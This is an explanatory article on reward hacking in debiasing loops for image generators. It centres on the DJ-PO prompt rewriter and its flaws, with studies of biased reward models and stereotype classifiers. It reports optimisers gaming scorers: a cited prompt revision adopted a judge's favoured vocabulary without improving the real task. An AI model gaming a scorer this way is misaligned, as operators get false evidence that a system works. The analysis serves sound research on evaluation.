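# Reward hacking of learned bias and stereotype scorers by optimised inputs

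## What a bias scorer is and what it means to exploit one

Image and text generators often reproduce stereotypes about groups of people. One remedy is to change the request before it reaches the generator. Some systems do this automatically, using a trained model to estimate how stereotyped a request or its result is and searching for a wording that the model rates as less stereotyped. A search guided only by this rating can find wordings that the model mistakenly rates as fair, so the rating improves while the pictures or texts stay as skewed as before. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

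Pictures of CEOs show the kind of skew at issue. In the counts of *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), women made up between 1.4% and 18.5% of generated CEOs, depending on which of four wordings the prompt had. Suppose a user types "a CEO in an office" into a system that tries to correct for this. Four things happen:

1. The system takes in the prompt as the user wrote it.
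2. A scorer rates the prompt, say at 0.8 on a scale where 0 means free of stereotype and 1 means strongly stereotyped.
3. A rewriter proposes other wordings, and the scorer rates each of them.
4. The version with the lowest rating goes to the image generator.

The *scorer* is a trained model that gives a text, prompt or image a number meant to measure how biased or stereotyped it is. A stereotypicality score estimates how closely an output matches a common stereotype. In this example, a higher score means a more stereotyped output, though some scorers use the opposite scale. The *rewriter* is the component, often a language model, that proposes changed inputs. The *optimiser* is the whole search procedure, which proposes inputs, scores them and keeps the best.

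Some real systems rate the generated images as well as the prompt, or repeat the loop several times. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a system for occupation prompts, allows up to five rounds and uses the language model GPT-4o both to rewrite the prompt and to check the rewrite against two acceptance thresholds. DJ-PO is a similar system that also rewrites prompts to avoid occupational stereotypes.

People want such a system to reduce social bias in what the generator produces, and this is the *target*. Social bias here means unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups of people, such as drawing nearly every CEO as a man. Measuring the target directly would mean generating many images for every candidate wording and asking people to judge them, so the score stands in for it. When the scorer reads only the prompt, the score can fail to reflect bias in the images, either because the scorer misjudges the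 wording or because the generator doesn't follow wording that the scorer judged correctly.

### What is inside a scorer

A scorer first turns a text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training places texts with similar meanings near one another. *KG-FairDiff* stores about 1,200 short statements about stereotypes, counter-stereotypes and cultures, and fetches the five whose embeddings are nearest to that of the user's prompt. CLIP, a model that several image scorers build on, places pictures and captions in the same space, so a picture's nearness to a caption indicates how well the two match.

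A *classifier* takes such a representation and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. People train it on labelled examples, such as sentences marked as stereotyped or not. Classifiers for toxicity (abusive or hateful language) and regard (how positively or negatively a text presents a group) work this way.

A *reward model* learns from comparisons instead. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and the model learns to give the chosen response the higher number. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, set out the usual formula. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer y to an alternative y′ is

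P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the model so that this probability rises for the responses people chose. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and rewards from two models are not on the same scale. Most reward models are meant to measure general helpfulness or image quality. To train a bias scorer the same way, one would ask annotators to pick the less stereotyped response in each pair.

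A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Annotators tend to choose more informative answers, which are usually longer, so a reward model trained on their choices can end up rewarding length, as Li and colleagues explain. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for faults in a leading open reward model by comparing contrast pairs, here two responses that differ in only one respect. On questions about politics, the model gave higher rewards to answers with triple spaces between the words. A language model acting as judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of the comparisons from the search round that found this preference. Researchers also call such preferences "biases", although this one has nothing to do with the treatment of groups of people. A bias scorer can have both this kind of bias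 and bias about groups.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, because they may compute the reward from features that happened to accompany the right answers.

### Reward hacking, in general and here

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When the optimiser can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including randomised ones, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. A real rewriter can reach far fewer behaviours,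 so the theorem does not predict that any particular loop will fail, but it does rule out an imperfect scorer that is both useful as a guide and safe under every possible search.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the older idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A stereotypicality score may track social bias well on ordinary prompts but fail to track it on the unusual prompts that a search selects for their scores.

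This is partly because a score discards information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes scoring as a compression that maps many different behaviours to the same number. In its example, a flawed scorer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Similarly, a prompt that will produce a mixed set of CEOs could get the same stereotypicality score as a prompt that merely contains the word "inclusive".

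Reward hacking of a bias scorer occurs when the score improves because of the scorer's errors while the outputs are no less biased. Overoptimisation is the stage of a search at which the score still improves but actual bias stops falling or rises. Hacking can occur before that stage, since an exploit can be available from the first rewrite.

Wahi (2026) reports a case with the same structure in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. An automatic procedure revised a language model's standing instructions, and another language model judged the results. One revision raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, and the judge was not scoring stereotypes. It is relevant because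 the search changed the input text and left the model's weights alone, as a prompt rewriter does.

### Four things a better score can mean

Suppose the optimiser has lowered the CEO prompt's score from 0.8 to 0.2, where a lower score means less stereotyped. The drop could have quite different explanations.

The first possibility is a real reduction in bias, where the generator draws a wider range of people as CEOs and they still look like CEOs. The second is no change in bias, where the rewriter has found words that improve the score but don't affect the generator, which still draws the same men in suits.

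A third outcome is substitution, where one stereotype or scorer fault replaces another. For example, images of CEOs might now include women, but only young, white ones. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that gender skew shrank and ethnic skew grew when they fine-tuned a video generator against HPSv2.1, a scorer of general image preference. They measured gender skew as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, so that 0 is parity and 0.5 means three men for every woman. It fell from 0.80 to 0.23. On prompts that named no ethnicity, the chance that two random videos showed people of different ethnic groups also fell, from about 14% to 10%. Because the optimisation changed the generator's weights and HPSv2.1 is not a bias scorer, the result shows only that the two skews can move in opposite directions.

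The last outcome is that the output loses what the user asked for, as when a request for a CEO produces an empty boardroom, which avoids the stereotype by leaving out the person. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports a hint of this in text reward models. Each model was given a short context and scored two continuations, a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one. Four of the five models studied closely scored the fitting sentence higher in 87–95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56%, and it was also the model that avoided stereotypes most strongly. A search guided by such a scorer would probably drift off topic, but the study was an audit and did not run one. The effect was also fragile, since InternLM2-7B behaved like the others when explicitly instructed to continue the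 text.

### What reward hacking is easily confused with

Someone who rewords a request for a demeaning picture until a safety filter lets it through also exploits a trained model's errors, but this is deliberate evasion by a person who knows what the filter ought to catch. An optimiser can exploit a scorer without that knowledge because, as Wahi points out, keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate the results on the scorer's mistakes. The harm also differs, since evasion produces an output that somebody wanted and the filter should have stopped, whereas accidental exploitation gives the people who run a debiasing system false evidence that it works.

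A separate problem arises when a general quality scorer, which was not built to measure social bias, gives higher scores to some groups. Optimising against it can add social bias that was not there before. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took images of people from different groups and paired them with prompts that mentioned no demographic attribute. They then adjusted the random noise from which the generator builds each picture to raise a quality score, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. With two of the scorers, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the images of Black people were classified as White after optimisation.

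Text reward models have comparable faults. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares the rewards for word-for-word identical responses when only the demographic term in the prompt changes from black to white. The reward was higher with "white", by 0.331 for responses a language model had written to the white version of the prompt and by 0.153 for those it had written to the black version. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. None of these scorers was meant to detect stereotypes, but their faults matter to someone building one that is, because a debiasing loop often also includes a quality scorer to keep the pictures good, and the two may conflict.

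### Why social bias is an awkward target

People disagree about what the right result would be. Women made up 15.0% of CEOs in the training data that *The Bias Amplification Paradox* examined, so the prompt wording that yielded 18.5% was slightly closer to parity than the data, though still far from half. Whether that result needs correcting depends on whether the standard is the training data, the actual workforce or parity. Cai and colleagues measure against parity but say they use it as a diagnostic benchmark for exposing skew, without claiming that equal shares are realistic or right everywhere. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) is about this choice of standard, and sorts its 30 occupations into high, moderate and low status. Status matters because the same share of women can be welcome among surgeons and less so among janitors.

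A scorer's designers also choose its categories. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), which compares neutral prompts with prompts that ask for diversity, has annotators label each person as male or female and as Asian, Black or White. A loop could score well on those labels while producing only people under thirty. The annotators whose judgments go into a scorer also bring their own habits. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study with 47 participants in which people ranked the faces they found more attractive as better images. They did this with pairs of real photographs, and even when told to judge image fidelity.

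A further difficulty is that much social bias is invisible in any single output. One picture of a male CEO is unobjectionable, but 98 in a set of 100 form a pattern. For this reason, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) generated 100 images for each neutral description it tested. Cai and colleagues argue that judging images one at a time also hides regularities in who does what, such as men in positions of authority and women in supporting roles. Detecting these patterns requires a set-level measure, meaning one taken over many outputs. But the scorer in the loop above sees only one prompt or picture, from which it can at best estimate a property of the whole set. Generators have a similar difficulty with the diversity prompts in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, which ask for variety "across the batch". That is hard to produce when each image is drawn separately.

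A single score can mislead even when it covers many outputs, because opposite biases cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models choose between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of the same text. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, seemed almost neutral overall, choosing the anti-stereotyped option in about 49% of pairs. But it chose the stereotyped option in about 64% of gender pairs and 58% of occupation pairs, and the anti-stereotyped option in about 57% of race pairs and 60% of religion pairs. Two tests of the same kind of bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed no measurable preference between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, yet it chose the stereotyped continuation in about two-thirds of gender pairs, more often than any of the other four models.

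## A worked case: rewriting prompts to avoid occupational stereotypes

The Diverse Job Prompt Optimizer (DJ-PO) rewrites prompts for images of people at work. Alex Zwakenberg and three colleagues at the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht described it in *Reducing Occupation Stereotypes in T2I models using Reward Models and Prompt Optimization* (2025), where T2I stands for text-to-image. They trained its scorer to judge occupational stereotypes. The system changes only the prompt, not the image generator's weights. The researchers also reported a fault in the scorer and another in the rewriter, which makes DJ-PO a useful case for studying reward hacking.

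In DJ-PO, a high stereotypicality score means a more diverse, less stereotyped prompt, which is the reverse of the scale in the earlier CEO example. The rewriter tries to raise this score.

### Where the labels came from

The designers chose 40 occupations and wrote a stereotypical, a neutral and a diverse prompt for each. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 generated the images. Ten annotators then ranked the prompts and their images by how stereotyped or diverse they were. According to the system's model card, Zwakenberg (2025), *DJ-PO Reward Model*, each annotator completed 20 ranking tasks, and together they produced 1,200 ranked items. That is six items per task, enough for every annotator to judge each of the 120 prompts once.

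The designers based their definition of "diverse" on Dutch equal-treatment law. It covered seven aspects of a person: religion or belief, ethnic origin, gender identity, nationality, disability, age and body type. Eight of the annotators were Dutch, one was Polish and one was Turkish, and their average age was 23.7. According to the card, the scorer reflects the views of this small group and may not suit other cultures.

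The diverse prompts received a mean rank of 3.83, the stereotypical prompts 1.98 and the neutral prompts 1.86, where a higher rank means more diversity. The neutral prompts did no better than the stereotypical ones, which is plausible because a generator has to fill in whatever a neutral prompt leaves open and often uses the stereotype. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), 77.5% of the CEO images from four other generators showed men.

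The only check of GPT-Image-1 itself is small. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 20 images for each of five occupations from neutral prompts. All the construction workers were men, as were 80% of the programmers and 35% of the nurses. With so few images, most of these figures could be off by up to 20 percentage points, and CEOs were not among the five occupations. Still, if the generator produces similar pictures for "a programmer" and "a male programmer", annotators will rank them about equally.

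The scorer's training labels therefore differed strongly only between the diverse prompts and all the others. On average, they were no lower for prompts with a stereotyped description than for prompts with no description.

To get more training data, the designers had the language model GPT-4o write eight paraphrases of each prompt and gave each paraphrase the rank of its original, for a total of 10,800 items. The varied wording makes the scorer less likely to depend on one exact phrasing. However, the paraphrases add no human judgments, and reusing the original's rank assumes that each paraphrase would have led to an equally stereotyped picture.

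That assumption is doubtful in some cases. Gupta and Brown also tried five neutral phrasings per occupation on four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The standard deviation of the share of men across phrasings averaged 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the version. Chance accounts for part of this spread, since each phrasing had only 20 images, but some copied labels probably describe pictures that the paraphrase would not have produced.

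### A scorer with 769 adjustable numbers

The scorer has two parts. The first is all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder that turns a prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers. The designers kept this encoder frozen, meaning that training did not change it. The second part is a single linear layer, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If e(x) is the embedding of prompt x, the score is

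s(x) = w · e(x) + b,

where w is the list of 768 weights and b is the constant. These 769 numbers are all that training could adjust.

The designers trained the layer mainly with a *listwise ranking loss*, which compares all the items in a list at once instead of two at a time. In its common form, it first converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of prompt i = e^(s_i / T) / Σ_j e^(s_j / T).

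T is the temperature, which was 0.5 for DJ-PO. At that temperature, three prompts with scores of 0, 0 and 0.5 would receive shares of 21%, 21% and 58%. The human ranks are converted to shares in the same way, and training reduces the difference between the two sets.

As with the reward models described earlier, the ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the constant b has no effect on it. The designers added a second term, the squared difference between score and label, which depends on the absolute level of the scores, but they gave it a weight of only 0.01.

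DJ-PO compares every score with a fixed threshold of 0.12, which its designers chose from a smoothed curve of the scores in the training data. Training grouped the items by occupation, so the ranking loss taught the scorer to order prompts for the same job but did little to make scores comparable between jobs, such as CEO and nurse. The same threshold could well be stricter for some occupations than for others.

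*DJ-PO Reward Model* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.49 for the scorer, up from 0.06 after the first of twelve passes through the data. A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The card calls the result moderate to strong. The paper describes it as agreement with the training data, so it doesn't show how well the scorer ranks prompts outside that data. On the other hand, annotators disagree with one another, so even the best possible scorer could not match all of them with a single number per prompt.

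The published correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a scorer that detects diversity wording but has not learned which people are stereotypical for which jobs. As a rough calculation, suppose the ranks were spread evenly over six places, as the number of tasks suggests. A scorer that recognised only whether a prompt was one of the diverse ones, and gave all the others the same score, would then have a correlation of about 0.53 with the individual ranks. This does not prove that DJ-PO's scorer works this way, and the calculation depends on how the designers numbered the ranks. That numbering is uncertain because the three mean ranks average 2.56, while places numbered 1 to 6 would average 3.5.

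### The loop, and the case for keeping it cheap

Suppose a user types "Generate an image of a CEO", the example prompt on the model card. DJ-PO handles it as follows:

1. The scorer rates the prompt.
2. If the score is 0.12 or higher, the prompt goes to the image generator as it is.
3. If the score is lower, a language model rewrites the prompt to make the person less stereotypical, and the scorer rates the new version.
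4. The rewriter can make up to three attempts.

The system generates no images until the final step, which is the designers' main argument for the approach, and a good one. Scoring the original prompt and three rewrites takes four runs of a small text model, which an ordinary computer can do. Measuring the share of women among 100 images for each version would require generating 400 images before the user received one. Systems can also score single images or whole sets of images, but both require more computation.

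Rewriting the prompt has other advantages. It needs no access to the generator's weights, so it suits commercial models available only through an online service. The rewritten prompt is an ordinary sentence that a user can read and correct. The loop also leaves prompts above the threshold alone, so a user who has already described an unusual CEO should get that description back unaltered.

The drawback of this saving is that the scorer must predict from the words what the generator will draw, and it learned to do so from only one generator's pictures. If an operator switches to another generator, or if the developer changes how the current one draws people, the old labels may no longer fit, and the scorer cannot detect this. *DJ-PO Reward Model* describes the scorer as a research prototype and advises against using it on its own.

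### The human test

To test the whole system, the designers had twenty raters give 200 rankings of images made from the original and optimised prompts. The optimised images received a mean rank of 4.45 (standard deviation 1.03) and the unoptimised images 2.55 (standard deviation 0.63), where a higher rank again means less stereotyped. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Welch's t-test, t(31.34) = 7.02, p < 0.001).

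These numbers are consistent with one another. With 20 values on each side, the means and standard deviations give

t = (4.45 − 2.55) / √(1.03²/20 + 0.63²/20) ≈ 7.04,

which matches the published value apart from rounding. The two means average 3.5, as ranks from 1 to 6 should, so they are probably on a different scale from the 3.83, 1.86 and 1.98 of the training data. Nobody should compare 4.45 with 3.83 and conclude that the rewriter beat the hand-written diverse prompts.

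The effect is large. If each list contained three optimised and three unoptimised images, the mean ranks could differ by at most 3 places, and the observed gap of 1.9 would mean that an optimised image outranked an unoptimised one in about 82% of comparisons. Welch's test treats the two sets of ranks as independent, but an image in a shared list can rise only if another falls. With a gap this wide, a more suitable test would very likely give the same result.

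So the raters did find the images less stereotyped, and this is human evidence about the pictures themselves, which a rise in the scorer's own number would not have provided. What the test leaves open is how much the scorer had to do with it. The optimised images came from prompts that a language model had rewritten with the aim of making them more diverse. The scorer decided which prompts to rewrite and when to stop. To separate the two contributions, the designers would have needed a third group of images, made from prompts that the same language model had rewritten without any score. (Such control rewrites are useful for testing any system of this kind.)

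The rewriting alone might explain much of the gain. The hand-written diverse prompts in the training data had produced a mean rank about two places above the neutral ones before any scorer existed. An operator who told a language model to diversify every occupation prompt once might get similar results. In that case the scorer would still be useful if it spared good prompts from needless rewriting, but it would not have caused the improvement in the images. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from one in which the scorer was essential.

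Ranking the pictures by stereotype also does not show whether they still depicted what the user had asked for. The paper was presented at the yearly conference on artificial intelligence and machine learning for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, but its acceptance there adds little assurance on points like these. According to BNAIC/BeNeLearn's *conference report bnaic benelearn 2025* (2025), the organisers accepted 92 of 95 submissions, including thesis abstracts and late-breaking work.

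### Why "male CEO" might score higher than "CEO"

Zwakenberg and colleagues found that their scorer rated "male CEO" as more diverse than "CEO". The score should have fallen or, at best, stayed the same, because a generator given "CEO" will draw mostly men but may sometimes draw a woman, and adding "male" removes that chance.

The study reports the error, but this explanation of it is an inference from how the designers built the scorer. Short, plain prompts such as "CEO" had low labels, while prompts that mentioned a personal attribute, such as age, disability or ethnic origin, had high ones. The simplest rule that fits these labels is that a prompt is diverse if it describes the person. "Male" describes the person, so it earns credit under this rule even though the generator would have drawn a man anyway.

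The formula for the score shows how this could happen. The effect of adding the word is

s("male CEO") − s("CEO") = w · (e("male CEO") − e("CEO")).

The bracket on the right is the change in the embedding that adding "male" causes. Adding "female", "elderly" or "disabled" changes the embedding differently. But all four words turn a prompt about a job into a prompt about a particular kind of person, so the changes probably share a direction. If training gave that direction a positive weight, adding any of the four words would raise the score.

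A more careful rule would have been hard for this scorer to learn, because whether "male" is stereotypical depends on the job. "Female" should score higher than "male" for a CEO and lower for a nurse. A score that just added one number for the job and one for the gender could not do this, because the number for "female" would have to be larger than the number for "male" in the CEO example and smaller in the nurse example.

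DJ-PO's scorer isn't quite this limited, since the encoder reads the whole prompt and may give "male nurse" an embedding that the two words separately would not predict. But the linear layer can use such a distinction only if the frozen encoder provides it. The designers did not train the encoder for this purpose, and the layer had only 120 original prompts from which to learn to detect the distinction.

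The stereotypical prompts did not correct the mistake, though one would expect them to, since some may well have described the typical holder of a job. Their mean rank was 1.98, against 1.86 for the neutral prompts, so a scorer that placed "male CEO" a little above "CEO" would be following the average order of its labels.

The scorer's weights are public, so anyone could easily test this explanation by scoring phrases with and without an added descriptor, such as "left-handed CEO" against "CEO", or "male nurse" and "female nurse" against "nurse". If "left-handed" raises the score, and "male" and "female" both raise it by similar amounts for both jobs, the scorer is rewarding any added description. If "female" raises the score more for "CEO" than for "nurse", the scorer has learned at least part of the right rule, and the error has another cause.

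The harm from this error depends on its size. A prompt passes at a score of 0.12, so a small undeserved increase matters only for prompts just below that threshold. If "CEO" scored 0.10 and "male CEO" scored 0.13 (invented figures), DJ-PO would send "male CEO" to the generator as a successful rewrite, and the pictures would be more uniformly male than before.

### Why the rewriter kept choosing Buddhism

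The other fault was in the rewriter, a language model that kept choosing Buddhism when the instructions called for an unusual religion. If every engineer with a religion is Buddhist, the rewrites have replaced one stereotype with another, even though a single picture of a Buddhist engineer may look unstereotypical.

Language models seem to produce little religious variety when they describe people. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of people. When the request stated the person's gender, ethnic group or age group outright, the models mostly made the person Christian, Buddhist or unaffiliated. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, is a smaller relative of the model that wrote DJ-PO's paraphrases. It wrote 50 such profiles for each of twelve groups, and none described a Hindu, Jewish or Muslim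 person. It made 49 of the 50 Asian people Buddhist.

These requests did not ask for an unusual religion, and the pattern changed a good deal with the phrasing. When the researchers signalled ethnicity only by a name, GPT-4o-mini made 80% of the people with typically White names Jewish. The results therefore can't explain DJ-PO's fault directly, but they do suggest that Buddhism may be the alternative that models produce most readily. A generator that also associates Buddhism with Asian people might respond to "Buddhist" by changing the person's ethnicity as well, which the user neither requested nor expected.

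Artists who rewrite prompts by hand have met a similar difficulty. de Groote and Riccio (2026), in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, watched ten artists work with Stable Diffusion 3. One wanted an AI researcher who was not White and added "Japanese" to the prompt. The bright office became a dark one, which she took as a reference to the stereotype of Japanese overwork. Another asked for a tired café owner. Blonde women often appeared smiling and posing, while Gambian and Latin American women appeared unsmiling and absorbed in their work. The researchers call these effects "secondary biases". The study is small and involved no scorer, so it shows that rewording a prompt can replace one bias with another even without an optimiser.

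DJ-PO's scorer can't prevent this, because it scores the hundredth Buddhist as highly as the first. The human test probably wouldn't reveal the pattern either, since raters who rank individual images for stereotypes may reasonably prefer each Buddhist engineer to the usual one. Only a set-level measure, such as the number of different religions across 100 rewrites, would reveal it.

The two faults also need different repairs. "Male CEO" is an error in the scorer, and better labels or a more flexible model might remove it. The preference for Buddhism comes from the rewriter, and even a perfect scorer would not detect it if it scored each prompt separately. To remove that preference, an operator could draw the religion at random from a list and have the language model fit it into the sentence.

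### How hard DJ-PO searches

The "male CEO" error becomes reward hacking only if something finds and exploits it, and DJ-PO makes this unlikely. It considers at most four versions of a prompt, including the user's own. It also does not have to find the highest available score, because any version above 0.12 is good enough.

The rewriter provides further protection. A language model instructed to make a CEO less stereotypical will seldom suggest a male one, so the scorer rarely has to evaluate that change. This protection depends on the rewriter following the aim of the instruction. It would disappear if someone replaced the language model with a procedure that inserted one word at a time and kept whatever raised the score. Such a procedure could add "male" within a single pass through a list of common adjectives.

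Zwakenberg and colleagues did not run a search of this kind. They document a fault that an optimiser could exploit, but no case in which one did so and left the pictures as stereotyped as before. Their results also do not show that DJ-PO would be safe with more attempts or a higher threshold. An operator might well make either change in the hope of getting more diverse pictures, but both would give the scorer's errors more influence over which prompt is chosen.

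## Choosing what to score and how to train the scorer

Anyone building a debiasing loop has to decide what the scorer receives and where its judgments come from. It can receive a prompt, a single output or a set of outputs. The judgments can come from a model trained on human rankings, a classifier, or a language model that applies written instructions. With each choice, some changes can still improve the score without reducing social bias.

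### Prompt, single output or set of outputs

A scorer that receives only the prompt, such as DJ-PO's, has to predict what the generator will draw. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* uses diversity prompts that tell the generator to "avoid stereotypes". A prompt-only scorer would probably rate these prompts as highly diverse whether or not the generator followed the instruction.

In *KG-FairDiff*, GPT-4o's check of the rewritten prompts has the same gap. The researchers chose its two acceptance thresholds, 0.75 and 0.80, by trying values on 20 development prompts. They measured the images separately with FairFace, a classifier that estimates race, gender and age from a face, so the loop could accept a prompt whose images were as skewed as before.

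Scoring prompts one at a time can also reject good ones. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* splits a request for a doctor into "a doctor with light skin", "a doctor with medium skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", and the images match the proportions the user wants only when combined. A scorer that treated light-skinned doctors as the stereotype would penalise the first prompt, even though the balanced set needs it.

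Rating the images removes the need to guess what the generator will draw, but rating them one at a time creates a different problem. Suppose an image scorer gives 0.8 to a picture of a female CEO and 0.2 to a picture of a male one, where higher means less stereotyped. If a fraction p of the images show women, the average score is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A set of 50 different women and 50 different men averages 0.5, while 100 near-identical pictures of one woman average 0.8, so an optimiser would choose the second set. Giving women and men different scores from these doesn't help, because the average changes linearly with the share of women and is therefore highest at all women or all men. If the scorer rates both equally, 98 men and 2 women score as well as an even split. As with DJ-PO's repeated Buddhists, the scorer rates each output without information about the others.

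A set-level score can use that information. *HoloFair* (2026), a method that trains image generators, produces a group of N images and rewards each one according to how rare its category is in the group. For an attribute with two categories, the reward for an image in category k is

log((N − N_k + ε) / (N_k + ε)),

where N_k is the number of images in that category and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 98 men and 2 women, each picture of a woman earns about 3.9 and each picture of a man about −3.9. In an even split, both earn 0. The same picture of a woman would earn a large negative reward in a set of 100 women, though *HoloFair* limits extreme values.

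Set-level scores still depend on what someone chooses to count. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measures which demographic groups appear in batches of 16 images, using FairFace labels. A batch could score well on race and gender while showing only young people in identical suits. Images without a detectable face get no label, so the researchers report their share separately.

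Someone also has to choose the right proportion. Gupta and Brown needed a reference figure for the share of women among cleaners. US labour statistics give about 29% for janitors and building cleaners, and about 89% for maids and housekeeping cleaners. The two researchers used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution. An optimiser would push the share of women towards 46% whichever of the two jobs the pictures showed.

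### Models trained on human rankings

The remaining studies in this section tested scorers, or their training data, on fixed texts. None optimised inputs against a scorer, so they show which errors exist but not how easily an optimiser would find them.

A ranking model has the advantage of learning from people's judgments of the outputs themselves. Its accuracy depends on how consistent and how numerous those judgments are. DJ-PO's scorer, for instance, had only 120 original prompts, and its correlation with its annotators' ranks is 0.49.

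Such a model can also learn cues that merely accompany people's choices. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic way to look for these cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that statistical tests find to be predictive of the label in two separate parts of the data. If there is a trained classifier to examine, another language model edits a pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

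They applied only the discovery and statistical steps to RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences between answers. In its safety questions, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which always predicted the preference label. Elsewhere, the cues included length, the number of list items and section headings. If people preferred the apologetic refusals, as seems likely for unsafe requests, a reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward the apology itself. A bias scorer with the same flaw might score "I'm sorry, I can't describe a CEO" above a fair description of one.

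However, a trained model does not always use a cue that is in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns that strongly predicted the label in two collections of film reviews, and the classifier they had trained relied on none of them. A developer who finds that longer prompts have better labels still has to vary the length of some prompts and check whether the score changes.

### Classifiers of stereotypes and toxicity

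A classifier needs a label for every training sentence, so someone first has to define a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, do this in unusual detail. They represent a stereotype by four elements: a target group, a relation, an attribute and the community that holds the belief. One of their examples is (Russians, look, armed and dangerous, United States). Their dataset, StereoDetect, contains 9,112 English sentences and uses these definitions:

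- A *stereotype* is an overgeneralisation about a social group that most of a society endorses, such as "Software developers are nerdy."
- An *anti-stereotype* is an overgeneralisation that the society would never expect, such as "Historians are athletic."
- *Stereotypical bias* is the use of a stereotype to judge a particular person or set of people.
- *Bias* is any prejudice for or against a person or group, with or without a stereotype.
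- A *neutral* statement is a fact or a plain falsehood that doesn't overgeneralise, even if it names a group.

In the dataset, one label covers both kinds of bias, and neutral sentences have different labels depending on whether they name a group.

To train a classifier, developers usually take an existing language model and adjust its weights until it gives the correct label a high probability. They often report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the stereotypes and most of what it flags is a stereotype. The best model trained on StereoDetect, Gemma-2-9b, reached 0.90 for both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes.

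Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, obtained similar results for stereotypes. Their dataset, StereoBias, has 5,012 sentences labelled separately for stereotype and bias. The best classifiers reached average F1 scores of 0.90 for stereotypes and 0.77 for bias. Bias was also harder for people to label. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.62 for bias and 0.77 for stereotypes.

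These scores come from held-out sentences of the same dataset, and performance can fall sharply on other data. Detectors trained on two older datasets reached F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.50 for stereotypes on StereoDetect's test sentences. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions, since a biased remark about an individual could count as a stereotype in the older datasets. Still, an optimiser's prompts will resemble the training sentences less than held-out sentences do, so a developer should expect a score below 0.90 in use.

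A toxicity classifier's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some kinds of comments. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 online comments. BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall, but only 59.0% in the worst combination of demographic group and label. The researchers also found ten surface patterns that influenced both models, six of which contained words for demographic groups. They often removed several patterns in the same edit, so the effect of each one alone may be smaller than they measured.

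Retraining the last layer on balanced examples raised this worst figure to 71.8%. Another correction method made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments about all eight groups but worse at catching toxic ones, compared with a version that relied on simpler word statistics. So a developer who suppresses the influence of group names should check for missed toxic comments as well as harmless comments wrongly flagged. Developers train regard classifiers in much the same way, so the same checks would suit those classifiers.

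### Language models with written instructions

A developer can also have a language model score the text against a rubric, a set of written rating criteria. This needs no training data, and the developer can change the definition of a stereotype by editing the rubric.

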